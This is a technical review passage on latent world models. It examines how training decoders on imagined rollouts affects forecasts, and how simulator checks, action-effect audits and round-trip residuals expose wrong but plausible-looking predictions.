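The loss in Rollout-LaSDI trained the encoder, the latent dynamics and the decoder together, so the result doesn't show how much the decoder itself improved. In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a loss on decoded rollouts to a Dreamer-type agent that uses body sensors and laser distance readings. They reasoned that rollout latents can be consistent with one another and still be hard to decode. Their ablations removed three other parts of the model but kept this loss, so they don't show its effect.

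### Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction

Shah and Shrestha studied the loss on its own in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026). They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. The system is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states eventually lead to unrelated ones. Each observation $o_t$ contains the values of a field at 64 points along a line, which the encoder reduces to a latent of 32 numbers.

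Four losses train the baseline model. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the encoded latent, $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the rollout latent after $k$ free-running steps, and $\bar z_t$ comes from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that provides stable targets. The training code averages each loss over time.

$$L_{\text{TF}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t) - \bar z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{R}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+k} - \bar z_{t+k} \rVert^2,$$

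$$L_{\text{OBS}} = \lVert D(\mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t)) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = \lVert D(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2 .$$

$L_{\text{TF}}$ is the teacher-forcing loss, and $L_{\text{R}}$ trains the model on free-running rollouts in latent space. $L_{\text{recon}}$ trains the decoder on encoded latents, and $L_{\text{OBS}}$ trains it on one-step predictions. The baseline's decoder is therefore better trained to decode predicted latents than the decoder of a model like DINO-WM, which learns only from encoded latents.

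Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction adds one more term, which decodes all $K = 128$ steps of the rollout:

$$L_{\text{RDR}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert D(\hat z_{t+k}) - o_{t+k} \rVert^2 .$$

Shah and Shrestha gave this term a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3. Setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers the baseline exactly, so the two versions differ only in $\lambda$, and both have 193,568 parameters.

They measured *valid prediction time*, which is how long the model can run freely from one encoded snapshot before the error in its decoded predictions first exceeds half the field's usual standard deviation. Across 64 test trajectories and three random seeds, the average rose from 3.87 time units without the new loss to 6.97 with it, or from about 39 steps to 70. The new loss increased valid prediction time in all ten configurations planned in advance, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50. It required 40% more decoder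 evaluations but lengthened training by only 5 to 10%. A decoder that outputs 64 numbers needs little compute, so these results don't show whether the method would be practical for images.

Even the better forecasts stay accurate for only a short time by this system's standards. Repeating the initial state stays within the error limit for 2.4 time units. A similar-sized network that predicts the field directly, without a latent, stayed within it for 7.00 units with the same training budget. The new loss made up for a weakness of the latent model, but the model still did not outlast this simpler network.

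### How much of the gain comes from the decoder

The gradient of the new loss passes through the decoder into the predictor and the encoder, so all three networks change. Shah and Shrestha do not say how much of the gain comes from each, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea.

In that experiment, the model has two decoders of the same shape. The ordinary decoder learns from encoded latents and one-step predictions, as in the baseline, and the rollout decoder learns only from rollouts. Shah and Shrestha tested the trained model with the ordinary decoder throughout, and also with a blend that shifts gradually from the ordinary decoder to the rollout decoder as the forecast proceeds.

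| Rollout loss in training | Decoder used in the test | Valid prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 3.87 |
| Yes, through a separate decoder | Ordinary | 6.13 |
| Yes, through a separate decoder | Blend of ordinary and rollout decoders | 6.47 |
| Yes, through a shared decoder | Shared | 6.97 |

With the ordinary decoder, which never trained on free-running rollouts, forecasts lasted 6.13 time units after the rollout loss had changed the encoder and predictor. Changing those two components alone therefore gave nearly three quarters of the total gain, and the share was two thirds or more in nine of the ten configurations. Most of the improvement seems to come from changes in the predicted latents, which either became more accurate or stayed closer to latents that an ordinary decoder can handle.

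The blend gives cleaner evidence about the decoder, since it receives the same rollout latents as the ordinary decoder. Its forecasts lasted longer than the ordinary decoder's in all ten configurations, by 0.07 to 0.64 time units. This probably understates the benefit of rollout training, because the blend takes 200 steps to shift fully to the rollout decoder. If it shifts at a constant rate, the rollout decoder has only about a third of the weight when the forecast fails. But averaging two decoders may reduce error even without rollout training.

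Shah and Shrestha instead conclude that extra capacity can't explain why the rollout loss helps. The second decoder adds 25.7% more parameters, but the blended version did worse than the shared decoder in seven of ten configurations. They found an exception with a latent of 128 numbers and a linear decoder, where the version with separate decoders lasted 0.90 time units and the shared one 0.43. Both results are very poor, but the difference suggests that a weak decoder struggles to learn from encoded and rollout latents at once.

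They also varied the width of the latent, using half the training time of the main experiment.

| Numbers in the latent | Without rollout loss | With rollout loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 1.41 |
| 24 | 2.77 | 4.73 | 1.71 |
| 32 | 2.60 | 5.90 | 2.30 |
| 48 | 2.27 | 5.67 | 2.50 |

Shah and Shrestha suggest that a wider latent has more directions in which an ordinary decoder is never trained, and that rollouts drift in those directions. This is consistent with the system's geometry. Its long-run states occupy a surface of about eight dimensions, which leaves about eight directions off the surface in a 16-dimensional latent and about 40 in a 48-dimensional one.

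But the experiment with two decoders is evidence that the decoder is not the main cause. With 48-number latents, the ordinary decoder lasted 5.47 time units when the encoder and predictor had trained with the rollout loss, almost as long as the shared decoder's 5.67. The loss may have kept rollouts out of the unfamiliar directions instead of training the decoder to handle them. The sweep has other weaknesses. Wider latents came with wider predictors, and the 48-number baseline did worse than repeating the initial state, which inflates the last ratio. Shah and Shrestha ran the sweep after seeing other results and call it descriptive.

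### Can two models' drift be matched?

Shah and Shrestha also compared the decoders at equal amounts of drift. At a normalised drift of 0.3, where 1 is the average distance between encoded latents of unrelated states, the decoded field had an error of 0.38 without the rollout loss and 0.28 with it. At a drift of 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47. The rollout loss lowered the error for all three seeds at every amount of drift they sampled. They conclude that the rollout-trained decoder handles off-distribution latents better.

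That conclusion requires a drift of 0.3 to mean the same thing in both models, but the rollout loss also trains the encoder, so the models have different latent spaces. Dividing by an average distance corrects only for differences in overall scale.

For example, suppose two encoders each store a quantity $p$, which determines the picture, and a quantity $q$, which barely affects it. The two quantities vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, but the second encoder multiplies $q$ by 3. The root-mean-square distance between unrelated states is then 2 in the first model and about 4.5 in the second. If both predictors get $p$ wrong by 0.6 and $q$ exactly right, the normalised drift is 0.30 in the first model and 0.13 in the second, even though faithful decoders would draw identical pictures. To reach a drift of 0.30 through an error in $p$ alone, the second model would have to get $p$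 wrong by 1.34. Comparing the models at equal drift would therefore make the second decoder look more than twice as bad as the first, even if both decoders were perfect.

The two models also reach a given drift at different times. After 3.9 time units, the normalised drift was 0.39 without the rollout loss and 0.33 with it, so a comparison at equal drift sets a later prediction from the model trained with the loss against an earlier one from the model trained without it. The models may also drift equally far in different directions, along the set of encodable latents or away from it.

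Li and colleagues trained six versions of their model to predict the sensor readings of a simulated drone. The version with the lowest latent error did not have the lowest error on any of the decoded quantities they compared. They attribute this to dynamics that damp errors strongly enough to erase useful information too. They treat decoded error as stronger evidence when comparing models, because the coordinates of separately trained latent spaces are not directly comparable.

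A fairer test of the decoders would freeze one world model and train two decoders for it, one on encoded latents and one on rollouts. Both could then decode the same rollout latents, with no need to match distances. *NeuroWorld* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used half of this design to predict brain scans of people watching films. The team trained the encoder and predictor without a decoder, froze them, and then trained a decoder only on rollout latents. Adding a decoder trained on encoded latents from the same frozen model would complete the comparison.

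### Better forecasts and better control

The forecasting experiments used one equation and no images, so they don't show how rollout training affects blur, missing objects or other visual faults. A decoder for video also has to render colours, edges and textures, which the equation's 64-number field lacks.

Shah and Shrestha also tested the loss on two control tasks, and again did not establish a lasting benefit. In one, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. They trained models on half, a quarter or a tenth of the data and averaged the returns over 20 episodes. A fully trained model scores about −178, and higher scores are better.

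| Share of the data | Advantage of rollout loss, same number of passes through the data | Advantage of rollout loss, same number of training updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +745 | +3 |
| 25% | +1,072 | +13 |
| 10% | +396 | −18 |

Because the number of passes was fixed, the smaller datasets also meant fewer updates (480, 240 and 60, compared with 960 for the full dataset). The baseline models were undertrained, and the rollout loss helped the model learn faster. Its advantage almost disappeared once both versions received 960 updates. On the second task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart and balancing it, the baseline did better at two of the three data levels.

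The rollout loss did make the models less sensitive to an error in the planner. When the planner wrongly reset the predictor's memory at every planning step, models trained with the loss scored slightly higher on both tasks than models trained without it. With the correct planner, the two performed about equally.

### Planner-chosen latents in Hi-LeWM

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli et al., 2026) trains an image decoder on predicted latents. Its system, Hi-LeWM, combines a frozen LeWorldModel with a second predictor that takes larger steps. Each of the second predictor's actions, called a *macro-action*, is a list of 32 numbers that summarises up to 15 steps of robot movement. A high-level planner searches for macro-actions whose final predicted latent is close to the goal, then passes the first predicted latent to LeWorldModel's planner as a subgoal.

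To make the subgoals visible, they trained a decoder on Push-T with a weighted loss:

$$\lVert D(z) - o \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert D(\hat z) - o \rVert^2 .$$

Here $o$ is a recorded future frame, $z$ is its encoded latent, and $\hat z$ is the high-level prediction for the same moment, made with a macro-action computed from the recorded movements. The rest of the model stayed frozen. On held-out data, the decoder's PSNR was 36.89 dB for encoded latents and 33.08 dB for predicted ones. The difference corresponds to a squared error about 2.4 times as large for predicted latents, but the rendered robot and block were still easy to recognise.

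Some of the extra error must come from the prediction itself. Caselli and colleagues also give no score for a decoder trained only on encoded latents, so the benefit of the second loss term is unknown. They argue only that a total loss of visual information is unlikely to explain the system's control failures, and the scores support that. The scores don't show that a predicted latent lies where the encoder would have put the same scene, which matters for a planner that measures distances between latents.

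The decoder did much worse on subgoals that the planner had chosen. In the examples shown, the decoded subgoals were diffuse and the block was poorly localised. Caselli and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between the predictions and the encoded latents of the recorded trajectory.

| Macro-actions used for the prediction | First predicted latent | Final predicted latent |
|---|---|---|
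| Computed from recorded movements | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen freely by the planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The planner's final latent was very close to the goal because the search minimises that distance. The search does not constrain the first latent, whose error was more than four times that of the prediction from recorded movements. Checking only the final error would therefore make the planner's predictions look excellent.

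The diffuse renders and the control results make it less likely that a large first error simply means the planner had found a different route to the goal, with the block in an unexpected but ordinary position. With the goal 50 steps away, the robot succeeded in 73.3% of trials when its subgoals were encoded latents of real future frames, but in 38.7% with the planner's subgoals. LeWorldModel without subgoals succeeded in 52.7%.

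Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions computed from recorded movements. The renders became sharper and the success rate rose to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the robot followed a fixed sequence of subgoals instead of replanning them. The higher success rate suggests that the unrestricted subgoals were poor latents, not just hard to decode. The sharper renders alone could not show this, because the restriction also brings the latents closer to those the decoder had trained on.

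The decoder had trained on predictions one high-level step from an encoded frame. The diffuse subgoals were also one such step away, but differed in how their macro-actions were chosen. Training on one kind of imagined latent therefore didn't prepare the decoder for another kind from the same predictor. A developer who reports that a decoder "trains on rollouts" should also say where the actions came from and how many steps the model predicted.

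Adding planner-chosen latents to the training data isn't straightforward, because the loss compares each render with a true frame, and the recordings contain no frames for actions that nobody took. A simulator could supply those frames by carrying out the planner's actions. But Hi-LeWM's planner searches over the 32 numbers directly, and the numbers it picks may not correspond to any sequence of robot movements, in which case no correct future frame exists.

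### Why forecasting conflicts with inspection

When a true frame is available, it may still be the wrong target for someone who wants to know what a latent represents. Suppose one decoder trains on encoded latents and, with weight $\lambda$, on rollout latents. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the densities of encoded and rollout latents at $z$. Let $\mu_p(z)$ be the average of the frames that the encoder maps to $z$, and $\mu_q(z)$ the average of the true frames at the moments when a rollout reaches $z$. Apart from terms that the decoder can't change, the squared error at $z$ is

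$$p(z)\,\lVert D(z) - \mu_p(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,q(z)\,\lVert D(z) - \mu_q(z) \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(z)$ to zero gives the best output:

$$D^*(z) = \frac{p(z)\,\mu_p(z) + \lambda\,q(z)\,\mu_q(z)}{p(z) + \lambda\,q(z)} .$$

For a given latent, the decoder should output a weighted average of what the latent represents when it comes from the encoder and what tends to be true when it comes from a rollout. These are the same if the predictor has no systematic error. Otherwise, the decoder's output falls between them.

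Imagine a predictor that underestimates how far the robot pushes the block. Frames that encode to a certain latent show the block 10 pixels from the left edge. When a rollout reaches the same latent, the real block is on average 16 pixels from the edge. For simplicity, let the decoder output only this position. With equal densities and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best output is

$$\frac{10 + 0.5 \times 16}{1.5} = 12 .$$

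A render that places the block at 12 pixels is neither faithful to the latent, which would require 10, nor accurate about the world on average, which would require 16. A decoder that outputs pixels would average the images rather than the positions, drawing the block at two thirds of its strength at 10 pixels and one third at 16. If the block is wider than six pixels, the two copies overlap and look like a single block with soft edges.

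A decoder trained only on rollouts would place the block at 16 pixels because it has learned to correct the predictor's error. This helps forecasting but hides the error from anyone inspecting the model. If the goal is to put the block at 16 pixels, the rendered plan looks successful, but the planner compares latents, in which the block is still six pixels short. It may therefore reject this plan for one that pushes the real block too far, and the render would not show why.

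Such correction works only for errors that follow a pattern. If the predictor places the block too far left as often as too far right, the latent doesn't indicate which way the decoder should move it. The decoder is most likely to hide the predictor's errors when it is added to a frozen model, as in Hi-LeWM, because only the decoder can change to reduce the error. When the loss also trains the predictor, as in Shah and Shrestha's experiments, training can remove the fault from the latents. The good results of their ordinary decoder suggest that this happened to a considerable extent.

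The formula looks more favourable for latents that the encoder never produces, where $p(z) = 0$ and the best output is therefore $\mu_q(z)$ for any $\lambda$. Rollout training thus constrains the picture for latents such as $(0.5, 0)$ in the circle example, whereas training on encoded frames does not. If rollouts reach this latent only when the object is equally likely to move to +60 or −60 degrees, the best picture shows a half-strength copy at each position. This is arguably the most informative render, since it shows the futures that the latent averages. If rollouts also reach the latent in other situations, the picture mixes their futures too.

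Squared error also favours faint pictures far into the future. Suppose the true field and the field that a latent represents each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$. A faithful render has an error of $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, while multiplying its deviations from the average by $r$ lowers the error to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. When $r = 0$, these errors are 1.41 and 1, so the decoder does best by drawing the average field, even if the latent represents an ordinary state. This probably doesn't explain the longer valid prediction times, though, because shrinking the deviations barely changes the correlation needed to meet the error limit of 0.5, from 0.875 to 0.866.

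A decoder may also get accurate detail from a source other than the latent. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* describes a decoder that also receives the previous frame. The more strongly training encouraged latents to be predictable over time, the more the decoder relied on that frame to reconstruct the image. This design made the world model much faster to train, but a sharp table edge in its renders may have been copied from an earlier frame rather than predicted.

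### A separate decoder for forecasts

Developers can avoid the compromise by training two decoders. One learns only from encoded latents and is used for inspection, like the diagnostic decoders of Bansal and colleagues. The other learns from rollouts and is used for forecasting. In the pushing example, the first would place the block at 10 pixels and the second at 16, and neither would output 12. Some users need only the forecasting decoder. Dong and colleagues want to predict brain activity, and Stephany and Choi want to predict a physical field, so a decoder that corrects the latent suits their purpose.

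Comparing the two renders can also reveal errors in the predictor. If the forecasting decoder repeatedly shows the block further along after a push than the inspection decoder does, the predictor probably underestimates pushes. A developer could confirm this by measuring the block's actual position in recorded frames. Shah and Shrestha had both decoders, but they blended the outputs to improve forecasts and did not compare them to look for faults.

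Using separate decoders while the world model is still learning can worsen its forecasts, since a shared decoder gave the best forecasts in most of Shah and Shrestha's configurations. If the model is frozen, a second decoder for inspection takes extra training time but doesn't affect planning. The inspection decoder still has to extrapolate when a rollout leaves the region it was trained on, and a difference between the two decoders' renders may then reflect the inspection decoder's error.

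## Checks against a simulator: rollouts that stay familiar and go wrong

A simulator can supply the outcomes of actions that nobody recorded, so researchers can use it to check imagined futures. They start the world model and the simulator from the same situation, let the model imagine a sequence of actions, and then run the same actions $a_t$ in the simulator:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{sim}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{error}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\,P(\hat z_t)_j - s_{t,j}\,\big| .$$

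Here $s_t$ is the true physical state, and $P$ is a decoder that estimates $m$ physical quantities, such as joint positions, from the rollout latent. If the model's rollout puts the T-shaped block on its target but the simulated robot slides past the block, the error is the distance between the block's imagined and simulated positions, which a sharper render would not reduce.

### Fifty imagined steps

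Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, ran this test on Dreamer-style agents that learn from images. Each latent combined a memory of 200 numbers with either 30 numbers drawn from Gaussian distributions or 32 categorical variables with 32 options each. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker run or hop. They trained five agents per task with different random seeds. They left out DreamerV3's other changes, so the results concern its type of latent rather than the full agent.

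To find familiar and unfamiliar starting points, the researchers trained five extra networks to predict the next latent. Such networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful, and how much they differ is called *ensemble disagreement*. For each agent, the researchers collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts, then picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They ran ten new rollouts of each kind from every chosen state.

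In the free-running rollouts, the agent's policy chose each action from the latest rollout latent. In the control rollouts, the encoder received a new observation at every step, and the predictor advanced only one step from the resulting latent.

| Measurement | Familiar start | Unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|
| Body-position error, control | Stays low | Starts high, then falls as observations arrive |
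| Body-position error, free-running | Grows | Grows |
| Ensemble disagreement, free-running | Stays low | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level |

Selection partly explains the last row. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, so later steps would probably be less extreme anyway. The familiar starts are better evidence. Selection would make their disagreement rise towards the average, but it stayed low while the body-position error grew.

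### Attraction to familiar latents

Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictor pulls rollouts towards latents that were common in training, which they call *attractor behaviour*. This can raise the error while lowering the disagreement. Suppose, for example, that a running robot falls on its back and stays there. Let its distance from a normal stride be 1, and let the predictor shrink that distance by 20% at every step.

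| Step | Imagined distance from a normal stride | Real distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ensemble disagreement depends on how similar the current latent is to those the networks were trained on, so it can be low even when the latent is wrong. As the imagined robot returns to its normal stride, the networks agree more even though the prediction gets worse. The error levels off, as in the earlier error bound for $L$ below 1, but only once the model's latent retains no information about the fall.

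The direct evidence for an attractor is a set of plots. For the best agent on each task, Berger and colleagues projected the latents onto two dimensions, drew arrows for the average movement in each region, and added individual rollouts. Rollouts from unfamiliar starting points joined the main flow of arrows on every task and with both kinds of latent. By contrast, a model that predicts body states directly became unstable when started from unfamiliar points on a similar running task.

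They describe these plots as observations rather than definitive findings, with good reason. The latents have at least 230 dimensions, so a rollout can join the main flow in the plot and remain far from it in dimensions the plot doesn't show. The policy also chose the actions, and a competent policy would also bring a real stumbling robot back to its stride. Convergence is a fault only when the real robot does something else, so the comparison with the simulator matters more than the plots.

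*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a partly similar result in another kind of model. The predictions of five predictors built on DINOv2 features moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, and they were too similar across different actions. However, the predictors did not show the full combination of signs that Vakalis had specified in advance for an attractor.

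### Rewards that are too high

Dreamer's policy learns from predicted rewards, so Berger and colleagues also compared these with the simulator's rewards for the same actions. The predictions were accurate in the control rollouts but systematically too high in the free-running ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar latents to which rollouts converge represent successful behaviour. A model whose rollouts always return the cheetah to full stride would then overestimate the cheetah's speed.

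Another possible explanation is that the policy, which learned to choose actions with high predicted rewards, also learned to exploit situations where the predicted reward is too high. Free-running rollouts with a fixed list of actions would help separate the two explanations. Berger and colleagues ran such rollouts to find unfamiliar starts, but they reported reward errors only for the other two kinds of rollout.

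Missed penalties could also make predictions too optimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, replayed the actions from 512 recorded trajectories in a world model and found that the model predicted rare negative rewards poorly.

### What the pictures show

The appendix to *Biased Dreams* shows decoded images and body states beside the simulator's true ones. Berger and colleagues used the first rollouts in their collection rather than picking striking examples. The control images stay close to the true frames. In the free-running rollouts, the imagined body moves less and less like the simulator's, whether or not the start was familiar.

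The pose in each image largely matches the pose that the body-state decoder estimates from the same latent. We would expect this if both decoders faithfully rendered a latent for the wrong pose, the familiar-but-wrong case. But the comparison was by eye, with no score for blur or distortion, so it doesn't show that the free-running images are as clean as decoded real frames.

### Can the body-position decoder be trusted?

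The simulator provides the true body positions, but the imagined positions still come from a decoder. That decoder learned from encoded latents rather than imagined ones, so it could cause part of the growing error.

The control rollouts partly answer this objection. They give the decoder one-step predictions, which it was never trained on, and its estimates from familiar starts remain accurate. The decoder therefore isn't generally poor, and it can decode at least some predicted latents accurately. But a one-step prediction stays close to an encoded latent, so the control can't show how the decoder handles a latent after 50 free-running steps.

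Low ensemble disagreement suggests that those later latents are familiar too, but five similar networks trained on the same data can also make similar predictions for a latent unlike any they received in training. The match between images and body states is somewhat stronger evidence, since two separate networks with arbitrary errors would rarely produce the same pose, though they could still share a bias towards common poses.

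A direct test would be to put the simulated robot through the decoded poses, encode the resulting frames, and compare their latents with those in the rollout. If they matched, the rollout would represent a real but wrong course of events. The test would require encoding whole sequences, because Dreamer's latents also depend on earlier frames.

Even an excellent model might have some body-position error, because a foot striking the ground slightly earlier can change the rest of a run, including in the simulator. Comparing two simulator runs from almost identical starts would show how much of this error to expect after 50 steps. Berger and colleagues' control does not provide that baseline, because it corrects the latent at every step.

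Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, dealt with the decoder problem by scoring rollouts in two ways. They replayed recorded actions in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. One score compares rollout latents with the encoded latents of the true frames. The other uses probes to estimate physical states from the rollout latents and compares those estimates with the simulator's states. They warn that the probes may fail on imagined latents, but the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 across models, tasks and types of input.

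That correlation could hold despite some probe error, as long as the error grew with latent drift. But for most models trained on images, the physical score was less extreme than the latent one, so probe failures are unlikely to have caused the problem. By either score, some agents earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. TD-MPC2's other components seem to have compensated, since rewards for its image-trained versions fell sharply on two of the three tasks when the researchers planned with its latent predictor alone.

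They also found that probes recovered positions from encoded latents much better than velocities. A single render cannot show this fault, because a decoded frame could have the swinging pole at the right angle even if the latent contains the wrong speed. On the cart-and-pole task, supplying the true velocities at the start raised TD-MPC2's latent score after ten steps from 30% to 81%, but it did not help DreamerV3.

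### What happens when the action changes

Planning requires knowing what difference an action makes. Researchers can measure that difference in a simulator by saving a state, running it forward with two different actions, and subtracting one outcome from the other. They then compare the result with the difference between two imagined outcomes.

Vakalis built a three-stage audit on this idea. In the main test, three LeWorldModel networks predicted how a change in motor commands would affect a simulated cheetah's torso speed five steps later. There were 96 groups of test cases, each with three starting states and six changes in the commands. A linear probe, fitted on separate data, first had to estimate the current speed from encoded latents. It then had to detect the real effect in the encoded latents of the real final frames. Vakalis used the probe to score the imagined effects only if it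 passed both stages, because a weak probe could have made a good predictor look bad.

The scores below are $R^2$ values, where 1 is perfect. For effects, a score below zero means the predictions were worse than assuming that the action makes no difference. PreJEPA is the DINOv2-based model whose predictions drifted towards its training data. In Finger Spin, a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, and the probe estimates the object's speed.

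| Task and model | Current speed | Effect, from real final frames | Effect, from imagined final latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA networks | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel networks | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel failed on Cheetah in the part of the latent that the probe reads as torso speed. The action's predicted effect on that part was nearly orthogonal to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The predicted change in the whole latent was still broadly in the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change.

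A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the latent records only leg position and torso speed, and a planner compares two commands.

| Command | Real change in legs | Predicted change in legs | Real change in speed | Predicted change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Taken over both commands, the predicted and real changes have a cosine similarity of 0.88, because the large changes in leg position are correct. The predicted speed changes, $(0, 2)$, are orthogonal to the real ones, $(1, 0)$, and twice as large. A planner that wants more speed would choose B, although only A provides it. The score for speed is

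$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-0)^2}{1^2 + 0^2} = -4 .$$

More generally, an orthogonal prediction $g$ times as large as the target scores $-g^2$. For $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, this gives −2.9 to −6.8, close to the scores Vakalis reports.

A render of either imagined outcome in the example could show the legs in the right place, but a still image doesn't show speed. This is an inference, because Vakalis scored latents and probe readings rather than renders. It explains how an imagined frame could look right to a viewer and still lead a planner to the wrong action.

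The probe may account for some of the failure. It detected little of the effect even in real frames, with scores of 0.13 to 0.20. As in the earlier example, it may also rely on directions in which encoded latents barely vary, which would make small prediction errors look like large changes in speed. Vakalis describes the pattern without claiming to know the mechanism.

It was not universal either. PreJEPA shrank the effects almost to zero instead of distorting them, and only one of the three Finger Spin networks scored below zero. On another set of Cheetah tests, LeWorldModel failed the second stage for actions like those of a trained policy, so Vakalis did not judge its imagined effects there. But for all 11 networks in the table, the probe's estimates were worse for the imagined endings than for the real ones.

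A model can predict outcomes well but still predict the effects of changed actions poorly. In a separate, coarser test on Cheetah, LeWorldModel's error in predicting physical outcomes was less than half TD-MPC2's. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, found a similar mismatch within one architecture. They retrained TD-MPC2's predictor on successful demonstrations, with or without random noise in the actions. The two versions had similar errors in the predicted state, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% better when pushing a cube and 48% better when inserting a peg.

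Their measure subtracts one decoded outcome from another, which cancels any constant decoder error but not errors that depend on the latent. It also requires exact resets to the same state, which for now limits it to simulation.

In *Do-JEPA* (2026), which also runs each saved state forward twice, the model with the lowest prediction error on an artificial test had not learned which part of the scene an action affects. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. A probe could read a gliding object's drag almost perfectly from one model's latents, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. The latent contained the information needed for a correct forecast, but the predictor used it wrongly, and every imagined frame could still show a normal object.

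### False successes and the limits of a better decoder

Wrong but ordinary-looking futures matter most when people use imagined videos to judge robots. According to *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), several recent studies have found that robot world models often produce plausible videos that ignore the robot's actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) had people judge whether generated videos showed a robot completing its task, and compared their judgements with simulator results for the same 240 action sequences. The baseline model often showed completed tasks after failed grasps. The line fitted to its results implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

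*WoVR* (2026) also reports false successes in long rollouts, and warns that a policy trained on them will learn to produce imagined successes rather than real ones. It starts rollouts close to decisive moments so that errors have less time to accumulate. *Rollback* (2026), by contrast, replayed the actions of eight failed real episodes five times each, and an automatic judge found no success in any of the 40 imagined versions. The model had already adapted to data that included those episodes, so this was an easier test than predicting new failures.

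A better decoder would not correct a familiar latent that represents the wrong scene. Training the decoder on rollouts could only hide the error, as in the earlier example of underestimated pushes.

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead improved the predictor and kept the decoder frozen. Their model predicts latents for video of a robot arm, and the decoder turns them into frames. They trained the model to make whole rollouts resemble recorded ones with the same starting frame, instruction and actions. This training reduced the average error in object position from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels in 256-pixel frames, and raised the chance of ranking a successful action sequence above a failed one from 71% to 85%. It also reduced the perceptual difference from the true frames by about 40%, so some of the visible faults had come from the predicted latents rather than from the decoder.

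## Warning signals computed without the true future

A robot about to act on an imagined future has no true frame to compare with the render, and outside a laboratory it rarely has a simulator that could supply one. Researchers have built several warning signals from what the robot does have, which is the predicted latent, the encoder and decoder, and the camera's current frame. Each signal detects only some kinds of error.

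### Three kinds of hallucination

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality. To control their model's training data, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games. Every frame comes with its action and reward, and every task has a working simulator. The actions came from trained agents, random choices and people at a keyboard, among other sources.

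Hansen and Wang held back ten tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on the other 200, following the Dreamer 4 recipe. They call the encoder and decoder together the *tokenizer*. The predictor starts from random noise and turns it into the next latent over several small steps.

They describe three kinds of failure. *Perceptual hallucination* happens before the model predicts anything. Given an unseen maze, the tokenizer may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. The predictor then simulates movement through the wrong maze. The picture can be sharp, so a viewer who doesn't know the real layout has no reason to doubt it.

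In *action-marginalized hallucination*, the predictor largely ignores the action, so the rollout looks like a plausible video of the task but looks much the same whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions between clips, and they count the actions as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10%. In *scene-diverging hallucination*, something physically implausible happens during a rollout, such as the ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play when a player scores.

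Perceptual errors were severe on the ten unseen tasks, where reconstructions of real frames had a PSNR of 17.4 dB, compared with 37.7 dB on ten familiar tasks, or roughly a hundredfold difference in squared error. Training only the predictor on the new tasks barely helped, and its rollouts were still over 11 dB worse than repeating the last real frame.

A developer can detect this failure without a future frame by encoding and decoding the current frame and comparing the result with the original. If the maze walls have changed, every rollout from that frame starts with the wrong layout.

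### Decoding a latent and encoding it again

For predicted latents, Hansen and Wang propose the round-trip residual:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z)) \rVert .$$

Here $\hat z$ is the latent that the predictor outputs. If the decoder renders an ordinary scene instead of what $\hat z$ encodes, the encoder will usually return the latent of that ordinary scene, and the residual will be large.

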